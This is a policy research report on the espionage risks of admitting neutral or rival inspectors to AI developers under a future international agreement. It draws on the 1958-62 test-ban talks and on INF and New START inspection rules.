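# Neutral or rival inspectors for AI developers' security: what arms control shows about espionage risk

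## What a foreign inspector would see, and who could be sent

Many arms control treaties require a state to admit foreign inspectors, who count missiles or measure nuclear material and report whether the state has kept its promises. Researchers have proposed similar inspections for a future agreement on artificial intelligence. Inspectors would visit AI developers, the companies or state bodies that train the most capable ("frontier") models, and might check, among other things, how well those models are guarded against theft. An inspector who checks this properly would learn where the defences are weak.

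Existing treaties use two broad kinds of inspectors. Under New START, the treaty between the United States and Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, each side inspected the other. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) send international staff. International staff seem safer than a rival's inspectors, but they could still pose an espionage risk because these organisations recruit them from countries that have their own intelligence services.

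### Why a state would check a rival's defences

A developer most needs to guard its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. Two states might agree to cap the size of new models, or to run the most dangerous ones only under supervision. A stolen copy would escape both rules, because the thief would not need to repeat the training run that the agreement limits, and nobody would supervise what the copy did afterwards. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests monitoring every running copy of a model by using strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre and then watching that data centre closely, which would achieve little if the weights could get out.

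So each party has a stake in the other's security, but the state most interested in inspecting may also be a likely thief. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google employee of stealing confidential AI documents on behalf of China, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, which carries Reuters reporting.

Scher and Thiergart describe AI inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and put up cameras. A security inspection has to go deeper. To judge whether an outsider or a disloyal employee could copy the weights, an inspector would probably want the site layout, the controls on access to rooms and files, the network design, the names of staff with access, and the developer's own list of unfixed weaknesses.

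The reporting on OpenAI suggests what such a list might contain. Five people familiar with the company told Reuters that it kept most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could read details of projects unrelated to their own work. Three said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools, including the "sandboxes" where researchers stress-test new models. OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories, that the shared one does not contain the weights, and that it now reviews its tools regularly. An inspector's file would contain the same kind of material, but it would be current and confirmed.

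Developers leak information even without inspectors. In July 2026, according to the same report, researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used a rival company's model to break into the accounts of several OpenAI employees and reached the shared repository. The risk of an inspection should therefore be judged by how much it adds to the risk developers already face from outside attackers.

### Three kinds of exposure

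Counterintelligence exposure is what a foreign intelligence service could learn, or whom it could recruit, because of an inspection. It can come from what inspectors observe, what their written reports contain, and the people they meet. A measure that protects against one of these may not protect against the others.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China declare their large training runs to each other. To check a declaration, monitors might ask for chip inventories, the connections between chips, network traffic and details of the training job. From these they could learn how quickly a state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks lie, which sites support national-security work and how a developer organises its most valuable industrial process. They could learn all this from checking computing alone, without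 inspecting the developer's security.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is less worried. Baker points out that nearly all states agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. States also allowed inspectors to stand physically close to secrets. The comparison works well for the address of a data centre, which is hard to hide anyway, but less well for a network diagram. Knowing where a base is doesn't enable anyone to steal a missile, whereas a way into the network may be most of what a thief needs to steal the weights.

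A written report outlasts the visit and reaches people who were never on the site. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much sensitive information a report can contain. METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, and the developer Anthropic had invited it to review internal data and interview staff. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing what was driving the company's speed-up would risk handing others a roadmap. He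 accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

METR was studying the pace of research, at the company's invitation, so the case only loosely resembles a treaty inspection. But it does show a limit of redaction. Anthropic kept the evidence from the public, but the METR staff who had seen it still knew it. Treaty inspectors would also remember what they saw, and their inspectorate would probably hold an unredacted file as well. Daley adds that a state must consider what a rival might infer from stored data years later, using better analytical systems than exist today.

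Scher and Thiergart expect interviews with staff to be an effective way of checking many kinds of claim. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) counts the IAEA's interviews with scientists and employees as part of arms control's gold standard for monitoring. But an interview also lets a foreign intelligence service learn who knows what and what those people are like. *The Front Line of the AI Race*, a Cipher Brief commentary on Chinese espionage, explains that with enough personal data on an organisation's staff, a service can tell who holds a security clearance, who is in debt and who might give in to pressure.

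This risk, too, already exists without inspections. In October 2026 the US Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. NDTV reports that he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who was trying to recruit him for a new AI venture. These are only allegations so far, and no inspection was involved. An inspection would add a list of the right people to approach and an official reason to talk to them.

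### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that monitoring has to make a state's arming transparent enough to prove compliance, "but not so much as to threaten its security". In their view, monitoring often cannot do both, and this is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their arms.

Their argument rests on a bargaining model with two states, one that might arm in secret and one that watches. Write τ for the probability that the watcher catches secret arming. The more the arming state stands to gain by cheating, the higher τ must be before cheating stops paying, and this sets a floor, τ_min. Opening up to inspectors raises τ. It can also improve the watcher's prospects in a war or an arms race, because inspectors see more than they came for. Above some ceiling, τ_max, no bargain holds: what the watcher could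 gain by exploiting its access, plus what the other state could gain by expelling the inspectors and arming, comes to more than the deal has to share out. Where satellites and spies cannot reach the floor unaided, a deal with inspections is possible only if

τ_min ≤ τ_max

If inspections revealed nothing except compliance, the ceiling would vanish and some deal would always be available, even with imperfect monitoring.

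Britain between the world wars is the closest parallel to AI security among the historical cases that Coe and Vaynman use to test the model. It resisted inspection of its forces partly because inspectors would have seen how little it had. The Admiralty noted in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen to a dangerously low level, which was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. A developer with poor security is in much the same position, because inspection would reveal its weakness.

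Other countries can misread a refusal to admit inspectors, as happened with Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. The office that concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, so inspectors could not examine its work without learning how to get at him. Iraq obstructed inspectors at sites linked to the office even after it had suspended the programmes, and high-level American officials took this as a sign of hidden weapons.

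Negotiators can sometimes ease the trade-off. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for what became the INF Treaty, which eliminated American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles. American policy makers eventually concluded they could not accept their own proposal. A later version opened only one production facility to intrusive inspection and relied on a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was a banned type, without revealing technical details of permitted missiles.

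There is no obvious equivalent of that sensor for a developer's security. At the missile plant, the secrets were separate from what inspectors needed to see, so a clever instrument could show them what they needed without exposing the secrets. Inspectors judging whether a developer's defences would hold need to see the defences themselves, which the developer has to keep secret. They could report only a pass or fail, which would put less sensitive information in writing, but somebody would still have to see the weaknesses to reach the verdict.

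Writers on AI verification have mostly worked on the easier problem of checking computations. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues call the trade-off between verification and secrecy the central political challenge for some of the agreements they examine. They think a few years of serious work on specialised hardware could let states check what happens in each other's data centres while protecting the secrets inside. Daley is more doubtful. He wants monitoring to have "filterability", meaning that the inspected party can separate the compliance claim from everything else and verify what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed. He considers it still conjecture whether this can work against a hostile state. Better instruments may not help, because information that serves to monitor an agreement can also give a military advantage (*Better Monitoring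 and Better Spying*, 2021).

Coe and Vaynman mention that a third party could in principle remove the trade-off if it had full access and revealed only whether the state was complying. But the rival would have to trust the third party to report any cheating it found, and the inspected state would have to trust it to keep the rival's agents out. The United States reportedly infiltrated the United Nations inspectors in Iraq.

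### Who could be sent

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish three models of inspector. In the rival-state model, or party-on-party inspection, the treaty parties inspect each other. Under the INF Treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. In the second model, the parties create a new body, as states did with the OPCW. In the third, they use an existing one, as when the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gave the IAEA, founded in 1957, the job of inspecting states that had renounced nuclear weapons.

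A database of arms control agreements at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre shows how often negotiators have chosen each model. It covers 99 verification mechanisms, or separate provisions for checking compliance, from 1959 to 2015. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, say these come from 31 agreements, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues say 33, and neither team explains the difference. Of the 61 mechanisms in bilateral agreements, 58 rely on the parties' own inspectors. Of the 38 in multilateral agreements, 53 per cent use the parties' own inspectors, 26 per cent a body that the treaty created and 21 per cent an existing body. Institutional bodies account for about a fifth of all mechanisms but carry out 9 of the 13 challenge verifications, which are meant for suspected violations.

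Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute the pattern to the number of states involved and the credibility of the inspectors. Two states can manage mutual inspection, but a large membership cannot easily coordinate hundreds of pairings, and a government finds it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as politically motivated. Their explanation does not involve espionage, though it may have influenced the choices. The database cannot show whether it did, because it records how negotiators designed their agreements, not whether an inspector leaked or whether a challenge inspection ever took place. It also omits agreements that failed because one side feared spies, which are the cases that Coe and Vaynman consider most telling. Nor are the 99 mechanisms 99 independent decisions, since each agreement contains about three on average.

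Both analyses came out of a short research sprint in April 2026 and used the same data, but the two teams made different recommendations. Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with bilateral oversight between governments and AI laboratories while preparing an international inspectorate for later. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new organisation, modelled on the OPCW, for any multilateral treaty.

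### Four controls

Whichever model the parties choose, they can limit the espionage risk by deciding who staffs the inspections, vetting inspectors and refusing some, restricting what leaves the site, and penalizing disclosure. New START, the IAEA, the OPCW and the draft AI agreements differ in almost everything else, but the same four choices arise in each, even if some are left open.

A treaty organisation employs its own permanent staff, the international secretariat, and bars them from taking instructions from governments. Secondment weakens that separation, because a seconded official is on loan from a government and stays on its payroll or career track. An AI inspectorate that cannot match industry pay may still have to rely on seconded experts, who later return to their governments. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the salaries of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000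 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

Vetting means checking a candidate's background before appointment. The inspected state can refuse inspectors through a procedure called designation, in which the other party or the organisation proposes a named inspector and the inspected state accepts or rejects them. This can keep out a suspected spy, but a state that refuses freely can also keep out anyone competent enough to find problems.

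Officials of the inspected state escort inspectors throughout a visit to limit what leaves the site. Rules on notes, cameras and the contents of reports serve the same purpose. These measures work best on documents and equipment, and hardly limit what inspectors can remember.

Penalties for disclosure have to cover that gap. Staff may sign a secrecy agreement, personally promising not to reveal what they learn on the job, either during their employment or afterwards. Its force depends on whether an employer or court is willing to enforce it, and an inspector who leaked on his own government's orders can expect that government to protect him.

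## The test-ban talks of 1958 to 1962 and the dispute over neutral staff

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union argued for more than three years over whether neutrals or rivals should check a ban on nuclear tests. Their talks opened in Geneva on 31 October 1958, and within a month all three had accepted that a treaty should include some system of control. Seismographs of the time could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the system would need people as well as instruments, and some of those people would have to work in the Soviet Union.

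### Who would staff the control posts

Scientists from both sides had drawn up the technical plan that summer. They wanted 160 to 170 listening posts on land and about ten ships, which probably explains the figure of 180 posts in press reports. The network was supposed to detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton (the force of a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. But the scientists left it unclear who would work at the posts (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003).

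*Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) is the fullest account of what followed, and draws on the negotiating records and interviews with many of the participants. The West at first wanted 32 technical staff at each post, none of them from the host country. With communications and support workers, the whole network would have employed about 10,000 people, more than twice as many as the United Nations Secretariat.

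Under the Soviet draft of December 1958, citizens of the host country would run each post, and one or two officers from the other side would watch them. These officers could seal and check the instruments, countersign every report and record a dissent. The host country would supply the guards, and the officers would travel under its ordinary rules for foreigners. Semyon Tsarapkin, the chief Soviet delegate, said that each side would "control" the other. Jacobson and Stein remark that the plan came close to legitimising some national intelligence work by mutual consent. In this report's terms, the Soviet Union was proposing a limited form of rival-state inspection, while the West was proposing an international secretariat.

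By February 1959 both sides had moved a little. The Soviet Union offered four or five foreign supervisors at each post. According to The Press' *Deadlock at Geneva* (1959), a report in a New Zealand newspaper, the West proposed that the staff of posts in non-nuclear countries be one-third American and British, one-third Soviet and one-third neutral. That month a British member of Parliament asked whether most of the staff could come from uncommitted countries, meaning those in neither alliance, through an agreed panel of experts. According to Hansard (1959), the government promised only "a considerable proportion" of neutrals and noted that the Soviet scheme would include none.

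In July the West proposed applying the division into thirds to every post, including those inside the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union accepted the principle on 14 December 1959, on condition that the last third be split equally among Western allies, Soviet allies and uncommitted countries. On a staff of thirty, that would have left three or four neutrals. The West refused a fixed split, arguing that some countries did not fit the categories, that alignments changed, and that the organisation's chief executive, the Administrator, should be trusted to choose. The Soviet Union replied that he could then fill the last third with Westerners, giving the West two-thirds of the staff at every post. In June 1960 Britain offered to keep an "equal balance" between the two sides' interests when filling those places, but the Soviet Union still wanted a fixed split. The two sides also disagreed about whether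 a citizen of the host country should head each post.

For espionage, the number of foreigners probably mattered more than the share of neutrals. The American magazine TIME later reported that 19 posts were planned in Russia. With thirty technical staff at each, dividing the staff into thirds would have brought in about 380 foreigners, while the Soviet scheme of early 1959 would have admitted 95 at most. When the Soviet Union conditionally accepted the division into thirds, it came close to accepting the larger number. That is hard to explain if spies at the posts were its overriding concern at the time.

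The negotiators agreed on some protections in an annex of October 1960. The Administrator had to tell a state in advance whom he planned to send there, and the state could comment. This was an early and weak form of designation, and perhaps the most disputed point in the annex. If a staff member abused his privileges, the state could ultimately insist on a replacement. It could not arrest him while he was assigned to a post unless the Administrator waived his immunity, so the usual penalty for spying would have been dismissal from the post.

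The annex gave staff less protection from their own governments. A state had to grant its own nationals immunity for their official acts, but little else. Jacobson and Stein cite a legal authority who held that international officials need at least as much protection from their own state as from any other. An inspector from a neutral country could still come under pressure at home.

### "No neutral men"

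One of the Soviet Union's two separate complaints about international staff was that they would be biased. In February 1959 its delegates asked how they could be sure that such staff would not falsely accuse the Soviet Union, or cover up any cheating by the United States and Britain. They also pointed to the mostly Western staff of existing international organisations and doubted that Soviet nationals would get important positions.

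In the early United Nations, the Western powers could usually win a majority, and they had extended Secretary-General Trygve Lie's term despite strenuous Soviet opposition. Soviet relations with the UN worsened over its operation in the Congo in 1960. Khrushchev blamed Lie's successor, Dag Hammarskjöld, for the loss of Soviet influence there, and that September he demanded that three secretaries run the UN Secretariat instead of one.

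Tsarapkin brought the idea to Geneva on 21 March 1961, proposing a three-member Administrative Council with one member each for the Soviet Union and its allies, the West and the neutrals. The negotiators had already agreed on a single Administrator, most likely from an uncommitted country, and five deputies: one neutral and two from each side. He said the council's members would "act in agreement" but never explained what would happen if they did not. The Russian word for the scheme was *troika*, a team of three horses. TIME's *The Three Horses* reports a blunter explanation from him: "We are never again going to be caught with a neutral".

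Khrushchev's best-known remark on neutral staff comes from his interview with the American columnist Walter Lippmann at Sochi on 10 April 1961. *Hopes Fade At Geneva* (The Press, 1961) quotes it as "while there are neutral countries there are no neutral men". The newspaper presents this as a dogma of Khrushchev's on which Lippmann was commenting, so the English wording may be Lippmann's summary. Khrushchev was discussing the single Administrator, and Lippmann took him to mean that the Soviet Union would cooperate only if it had a veto over administration as well as policy. The remark concerned power in the organisation and is not by itself a claim that neutrals would spy.

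Khrushchev made a separate complaint about spying. In the same interview he described the Western demand for about twenty inspections a year as a demand for "complete reconnaissance of the Soviet Union". In May he told the American ambassador that control posts would be "merely spying organizations", according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 2888 from Moscow, May 24*. He added that he would accept any controls if the West accepted his proposals for general disarmament. That offer was consistent with his complaint, since a disarmed state would have fewer military secrets to lose, but it put off inspection until after a much larger agreement that nobody was close to making.

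Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs, quoted by Burr and Montford, that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Britain had resisted inspection between the wars for much the same reason. During the test-ban talks, the British physicist P. M. S. Blackett argued that the Soviet Union was relying on the secrecy of its missile sites to offset the West's larger numbers. Many strategists disagreed, and Jacobson and Stein think observation satellites had already made the argument partly obsolete.

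A three-headed administration would have done little about any of this. It would have let the Soviet Union block the organisation's actions, but a Western official would still have been one of its heads, with access to its files. The Soviet staffing plan would have done more, because it would have limited how many foreigners came in and how freely they moved.

### The Western reply

The Western delegates said that they had no espionage aims and that the intrusion would be small. They also argued that host-country staff could not be relied on if their own government cheated, because they would be torn between that government and the control organisation. They objected that the three-headed council would paralyse the organisation, and feared that accepting it would set a precedent for the United Nations. According to TIME, few neutral governments supported the council either, because they could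 see that a veto would harm the bodies they depended on.

The West's denial of espionage aims was the weakest part of this. The CIA saw a test ban as useful partly because it would "open up" the Soviet Union, and Eisenhower wanted inspection partly because it would expose Soviet society to "qualified observers". Neither proves a plan to put spies in the posts, but Soviet officials were right if they suspected that the West wanted more from inspection than seismic readings.

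The argument about loyalty could also be used against the West. If a Soviet technician could not be impartial about the Soviet Union, a technician from a country friendly to Washington might not be impartial about the United States. At one point the American Atomic Energy Commission held that no instrument operated by Soviet technicians was reliable. Meanwhile a panel of American scientists was suggesting large numbers of unmanned stations, a plan that depended on protecting instruments from tampering. Tsarapkin exploited the contradiction.

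The West did not want neutrals everywhere either. Besides the permanent posts, the treaty would have provided for on-site inspections, in which a team travels to the scene of a suspicious tremor. In May 1960 the West suggested that Western nationals staff the teams sent into the Soviet Union and Soviet nationals staff those sent to the West. The Soviet Union first wanted its own citizens to do the work under one or two foreign controllers, but later accepted teams drawn half from each side. Both sides were therefore prepared to use rivals for the most intrusive task, and neither proposal included neutral inspectors on the territory of a nuclear power.

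The United States changed its position on 30 August 1961 and offered to let nationals of uncommitted states make up half of each team. The other half and the leader would come from the rival side. The conference never discussed the offer. That evening the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and in November it proposed a treaty that relied entirely on each country's own detection systems.

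In April 1962 The Harvard Crimson, a student newspaper, urged Kennedy to answer the claim about "no neutral men" with a list of named scientists, such as the physicists Hans Bethe and I. I. Rabi, whose reputations would make a charge of spying look absurd. It thought the exchange should work both ways, but admitted that it would prefer the State Department, rather than Moscow, to choose the Soviet scientists. Khrushchev later told the British ambassador that the British and American scientists who favoured inspection were employees of governments "seeking to introduce spies into USSR", which suggests that the list would not have impressed him. Personal honesty doesn't fully meet that objection, since an honest scientist can still be questioned when he gets home.

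During 1962 the West gave up most of its position on the posts. TIME predicted that Kennedy would keep foreign-staffed stations and only reduce their number, but the United States became willing to accept posts that each country staffed itself under international supervision. The Soviet Union had proposed a similar scheme in early 1959 but no longer offered it.

### Three inspections or seven

The quarrel over on-site inspections lasted longer. In January 1959 the Soviet Union listed the decisions that would need the consent of all three nuclear powers, including sending an inspection team. It later offered to drop that veto in return for a fixed yearly quota of inspections. A quota would limit how much foreigners could see but still let them inspect some events without Soviet permission.

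The two governments then had to agree on how many inspections to allow each year. In the early 1960s the United States usually proposed twenty, based on checking a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union usually offered three. TIME's *A Bang in Asia* quotes Khrushchev as saying, "You cannot sneak spies into our bedroom." The United States came down to twelve and then to between eight and ten. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer in late 1961 and renewed it, at two or three inspections a year, at the end of 1962.

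By early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that both figures were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, rather than findings from seismology. Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five if the two sides could agree on how the inspections would work, but they had not agreed on that either. Seven inspections would probably not have revealed much more than three. The number had probably come to represent the larger question of whether the Soviet Union would tolerate inspectors at all, and Jacobson and Stein conclude that its offers were always too hedged to show whether it would.

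The treaty of August 1963 avoided the dispute over staff by banning tests only in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where each side could detect them with its own equipment. It therefore needed no posts, teams or Administrator. Senator Albert Gore had proposed stopping atmospheric tests first in a similar way in November 1958, a few weeks into the talks, arguing that national systems could already detect them. The treaty allowed underground tests as long as no radioactive debris crossed the border. By 1963 the United States thought that stations outside the Soviet Union could do as well as it had expected stations inside to do in 1958, but some tremors still could not be identified as earthquakes or explosions without a visit to the site.

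### How far staffing sank the wider ban

The dispute over staff was serious in 1959, but it does not seem to have been the main reason the talks failed. By mid-1960 the two sides were arguing only about how to fill the last third of the staff at the posts, and Jacobson and Stein judge that the control organisation was not then among the principal obstacles. The talks suffered more in May 1960, when the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory and the Paris summit, where leaders might have settled the remaining issues, collapsed. The incident must also have made Soviet warnings about espionage easier to believe.

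In 1961 the proposal for a three-headed council was enough by itself to block an agreement, but the Soviet Union may not have wanted one. John McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser, had concluded by April that Soviet negotiators meant to avoid a prompt treaty, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. In July Khrushchev told him that Soviet scientists had proposed a 100-megaton bomb and needed test explosions for it. Khrushchev added that the Americans might start testing first "and thereby help us", according to the Soviet text in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Record of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961). Jacobson and Stein think preparations for the autumn tests must have been well under way when Tsarapkin made his proposal in March. They also accept that Moscow was sincerely angry about the Congo and had distrusted a single executive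 from the start, so the council was probably more than a pretext.

Some officials in Washington also disliked the idea of a test ban, and found it convenient to undermine it by demanding an enormous control organisation instead of opposing it openly. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to continue testing, and their opposition could have led the Senate to reject a treaty. In January 1959 the United States also announced that underground tests were harder to identify than the scientists had thought, which raised the number of inspections it wanted. Burr and Montford say this conclusion turned out to be wrong.

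Through all the compromises, the Soviet Union still refused to let an outside body send people onto its territory against its wishes. Changing the mix of nationalities did not address this objection, and offers to include more neutrals had little effect on it.

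## New START and its forerunners: inspectors from the rival state

American inspectors began work in the Soviet Union in July 1988 under the INF Treaty of 1987. The test-ban talks had failed to get any admitted 25 years earlier. START I, signed in 1991, extended inspections to long-range nuclear weapons, and New START replaced it in 2011. None of the three treaties used neutral inspectors. The inspectors openly worked for the other side, so nobody had to decide whether they were impartial, and negotiators could concentrate on limiting what a rival's official could see, carry and record.

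### The list of names

Each government had to give the other a list of proposed inspectors within 25 days of New START's entry into force. According to the American government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, written for the Senate, a list could hold up to 300 people, all citizens of the inspecting state. Each side could revise its list every 45 days, adding up to 30 names each time. START I had allowed 400 inspectors and a revision every 21 days.

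START I's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* required each entry to give the person's full name, date and place of birth, and passport number if available. New START also prescribes the details for each person. START I did not require a rank, employer or career history, so an inspected state that wanted to know whether a nominee worked in intelligence had to look in its own files or ask its allies. It had 20 days to accept or object under START I, and about a month at most under New START, which required it to issue visas within 30 days of the first exchange of lists.

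New START lets the inspected state object to an inspector only if he is under indictment on its territory, it has convicted or expelled him, or it has already had him removed from the list for breaking the inspection rules. It cannot object on suspicion of spying alone. It can keep out an officer it once caught and expelled, but not one who has spied only in other countries.

These grounds are narrow because a free veto would let the inspected state choose its own inspectors. It can refuse aircrew for any reason, but they stay at the airport and are easy to replace. START I also let the inspected state freely refuse "monitors", the inspectors who lived permanently outside a missile factory. Monitors were on a separate list of up to 300 people. The inspected state therefore had more freedom to refuse inspectors who would stay longer.

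### During the visit

New START inspections required at least 32 hours' notice, twice what START I required for its ordinary inspections. A team of at most ten inspectors flew to one of the host country's two agreed airports. Diplomats from the inspectors' embassy met them there but could not travel on with them. Whatever its purpose, that rule kept any intelligence officers at the embassy away from the missile bases.

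The team leader named the site within four hours of landing. If the site was a base with deployed weapons, the inspected state then had an hour to stop moving anything large enough to be or hide a missile or bomber. It had 24 hours to get the team to the site. Most parts of an inspection had a limit of 12 to 30 hours, although the team could take as long as it needed to count the warheads on a missile.

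Escorts stayed with the inspectors throughout. The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* leaves the inspectors' movement and travel to the escorts' discretion. Inspectors could speak to base staff only through an escort, and some escorts had to come from the base, partly for security reasons. The team telephoned its embassy on equipment that the inspected state supplied and controlled. The analysis for the Senate says the rule on speaking to staff was meant to stop inspectors from making requests of anyone but the escorts. The rule would also have made it harder to sound out a possible recruit.

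The annex lists the inspectors' own equipment with the quantity of each item, including two 30-metre measuring tapes, two magnetic compasses and ten flashlights. Escorts examined everything on arrival and could impound any item they thought could do something unconnected with the inspection. They could do the same with personal electronics, which inspectors were not allowed to use at the site in any case.

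Inspectors did not take photographs either. If they had an unresolved question about an object or building, they could ask for a photograph. They agreed on the angle with the escort, who took the photograph with the inspected state's camera and printed copies for the report.

Satellite receivers confirmed the position of a missile silo. A receiver that the inspectors brought might be a disguised spying device, while one that the inspected state supplied might give false readings. Under the rules, the inspected state therefore supplied two receivers, and the inspectors could test them at two known points, one chosen by each side. The inspectors then sealed the receivers in a case, the escorts carried it to the silo, and the inspectors checked the seal before anyone opened it.

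At a missile base, the inspectors chose a missile and counted its reentry vehicles, the cones that carry the warheads. The inspected state could first cover each one, so that the inspectors could count them but not see their exact shape. If it declared that one of the objects was not a nuclear weapon, it could use a neutron detector to show this. If the detector belonged to the inspecting state, the inspected state could examine a sample of the same model beforehand and partly dismantle the actual device at the airport.

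Each government kept a copy of the final report, including any photographs and the measurements that both sides had certified. Inspectors could not publicly disclose what they had learned without permission from their own government, which needed the inspected state's consent to give it, and this rule still applied after they stopped being inspectors. It covered only public disclosure, so inspectors could tell their own government everything they had noticed, as their job required.

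These rules treat every inspector as someone who will collect whatever he can. They worked because the treaty needed only a few facts about large objects, such as their number, type and location. An agreement that copied New START's rules would protect an AI developer well, but the inspecting state would learn little about whether the model weights were safe, because its inspectors would have to see the defences themselves to judge that.

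### Removing an inspector

The inspected state could still have a listed inspector removed if it established that he was under indictment on its territory, had been convicted or expelled, or had broken the conditions governing inspections. Once notified, the other government had to take him off the list and, if he was in the country, recall him promptly. START I had almost the same rule and required the notification to include a reason.

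The last of these grounds matters most for espionage. A state that only suspected a nominee of spying had to let him in, but if it then caught him with a hidden recorder, it could have him removed for breaking the rules. The inspected state itself decided whether he had broken them, and the recall paragraph gives the inspecting state no chance to contest that decision before bringing him home. In principle, a government could abuse this power to remove a capable inspector, though the other side could do the same to its inspectors.

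For smaller breaches, an escort complained to the team leader. If they could not settle the matter on the spot, the escort could put a statement in the inspection report and the team leader could add a reply. Inspectors could complain about escorts in the same way.

Removing an inspector was close to the heaviest penalty available, as under the test-ban plans of 1960. START I gave inspectors a diplomat's protection from arrest and prosecution, and only an inspector's own government could waive his immunity from prosecution. New START also gives inspectors immunities, which continue to cover their official acts after they leave.

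### Thirteen years at the factory gate

The INF Treaty went further than New START because it allowed inspectors to live beside a missile factory. The United States had pressed for this in particular, according to the National Academies' *A Status Report on INF Inspections*. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and also made the SS-25, which it permitted. The two missiles had similar first stages, so inspectors had to check which one was leaving the factory.

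Scott Ritter describes the work in Truthdig's *Arms Control, With a Heart*. He did it as a Marine lieutenant at the On-Site Inspection Agency, the Pentagon body that ran the American inspections. The inspectors could not enter the factory. They worked from a shed outside the gates and used tape measures to check any vehicle or container large enough to hold a banned missile. They also walked the perimeter twice a day.

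At first they lived in an apartment building in the town, in a region normally closed to foreigners. They could travel up to 50 kilometres in their free time if they asked in advance and took a Soviet escort. They shopped, toured Tchaikovsky's birthplace and got to know the people they worked with.

In return, Soviet inspectors moved to Magna, Utah, where the Hercules company had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile. The first 24 Americans reached Votkinsk on 2 July 1988, and 22 Soviet inspectors reached Magna the same day, according to a history of the inspections hosted by the Federation of American Scientists.

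Magna is one of the few precedents for foreign inspectors posted at a private company's plant. The same history, in a passage on the Federation of American Scientists site, calls the right to monitor such a plant extraordinary and mentions a "difficult start" with Hercules. Before the Soviet inspectors arrived, General Roland Lajoie, the agency's director, promised the local press that American escorts would always accompany them, "to make sure they do what they have to, but no more".

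Both countries had destroyed the last of their declared missiles by May 1991, so the resident inspectors spent their remaining ten years making sure that no new ones came out of the gate. The American agency responsible for the work told The Moscow Times (2012) that growing trust had helped the two countries work together as political conditions changed. The agency was judging its own programme, but nothing in the public record suggests that espionage brought the arrangement close to collapse.

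New START dropped resident inspectors. Instead, each side gave 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuelled long-range missile left a factory, which helped the other side track it by satellite. The two presidents had asked for simpler and cheaper verification, so the change doesn't prove that either side had been losing secrets to resident inspectors.

### Suspected spies on the lists

The best evidence that intelligence officers were among the proposed inspectors comes from the start of the INF inspections. In the summer of 1988 the United States refused eight Soviet nominees as suspected spies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *8 Soviet Missile Pact Inspectors Barred as Spies* (1988). The newspaper's unnamed sources said the men had past links to Soviet intelligence, though not necessarily to operations against the United States.

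Seven of the eight Soviet inspectors the Americans refused would have lived at Magna. Each side had supplied a list of 200 names for its resident post, so the Americans refused about 3.5 per cent of the Soviet list. They did not have to give a reason for these seven refusals. They refused the eighth, a short-visit inspector, because the United States or one of its allies had already declared him unwelcome as a diplomat.

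This figure is a poor estimate of how many intelligence officers were on the lists. The newspaper could not find out whether American officials had identified others and let them in. One source said they would refuse a known agent "unless we want to let them in knowingly", to compromise him or watch whom he met. Some officers must also have had intelligence careers that the Americans knew nothing about.

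The Soviet Union refused none of the American nominees, although many had the kind of background that Washington was screening for. Ritter recalls that the agency recruited from the American military mission in Potsdam, whose unstated job, he says, was to spy on Soviet forces in East Germany. Lajoie had commanded that mission. The two colonels who took turns running the Votkinsk site had both been military attachés in Moscow, a post that usually involves collecting information on the host country's forces.

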